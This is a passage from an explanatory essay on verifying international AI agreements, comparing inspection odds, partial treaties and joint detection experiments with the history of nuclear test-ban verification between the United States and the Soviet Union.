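Supporters of inspection reply that checks can be worthwhile without catching every violation. Suppose each of the six methods that Baker and colleagues describe has a 30 per cent chance of exposing a secret programme. If the methods work independently, the chance that at least one succeeds is 88 per cent. In the ten-state example, a penalty of 12 would then be enough to deter cheating, compared with more than 40 when inspectors catch only one cheat in four. In practice the methods would overlap, so a government that hides its programme on a military base with loyal staff could defeat several at once.

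States have often settled for incomplete checks. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) recounts that in early 1963 the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year to verify a complete ban on nuclear tests, while the United States wanted seven. Instruments could not always distinguish an underground test from an earthquake. The two governments never agreed on a number, so they banned all tests except underground ones. Belfield notes that when the two countries agreed to limit their missiles in the early 1970s, they relied on satellites and other remote methods to verify compliance.

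The 1963 test ban treaty did not end the arms race, but it stopped the Soviet Union and the United States from spreading radioactive fallout through the air. An AI agreement could also be partial, covering large data centres and released models but not small clusters. States would then have to remember what the agreement left out when they read clean inspection reports. The IAEA's clean reports on Iraq in the 1980s, for example, did not show that Iraq's neighbours were safe.

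Daley considers an agreement under which the United States and China warn each other before any very large training run. Neither would have to limit its AI development, and a sudden advance would be less likely to cause panic. But a country that expected even a short lead to bring lasting dominance would have little reason to give the warning. Better monitoring can also make agreement harder, because it may reveal more secrets, and domestic opponents can use any remaining doubt to demand more access.

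Panda and McKeon argue that the main obstacles to nuclear verification have been political, and they expect the same for AI. They still want technical work to start before an agreement seems likely. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), a paper by Chinese and Western researchers, also calls for research on methods that both countries could trust.

Joint research of this kind has a precedent. In 1988 American and Soviet scientists measured nuclear explosions at each other's test sites to compare their methods. Two years later both countries ratified a 1974 treaty limiting the size of underground tests. The United States and China could try something similar with a small AI cluster. One team would hide a training run among ordinary work, and the other would try to find it with a power meter. Neither country would have to reveal a valuable model.
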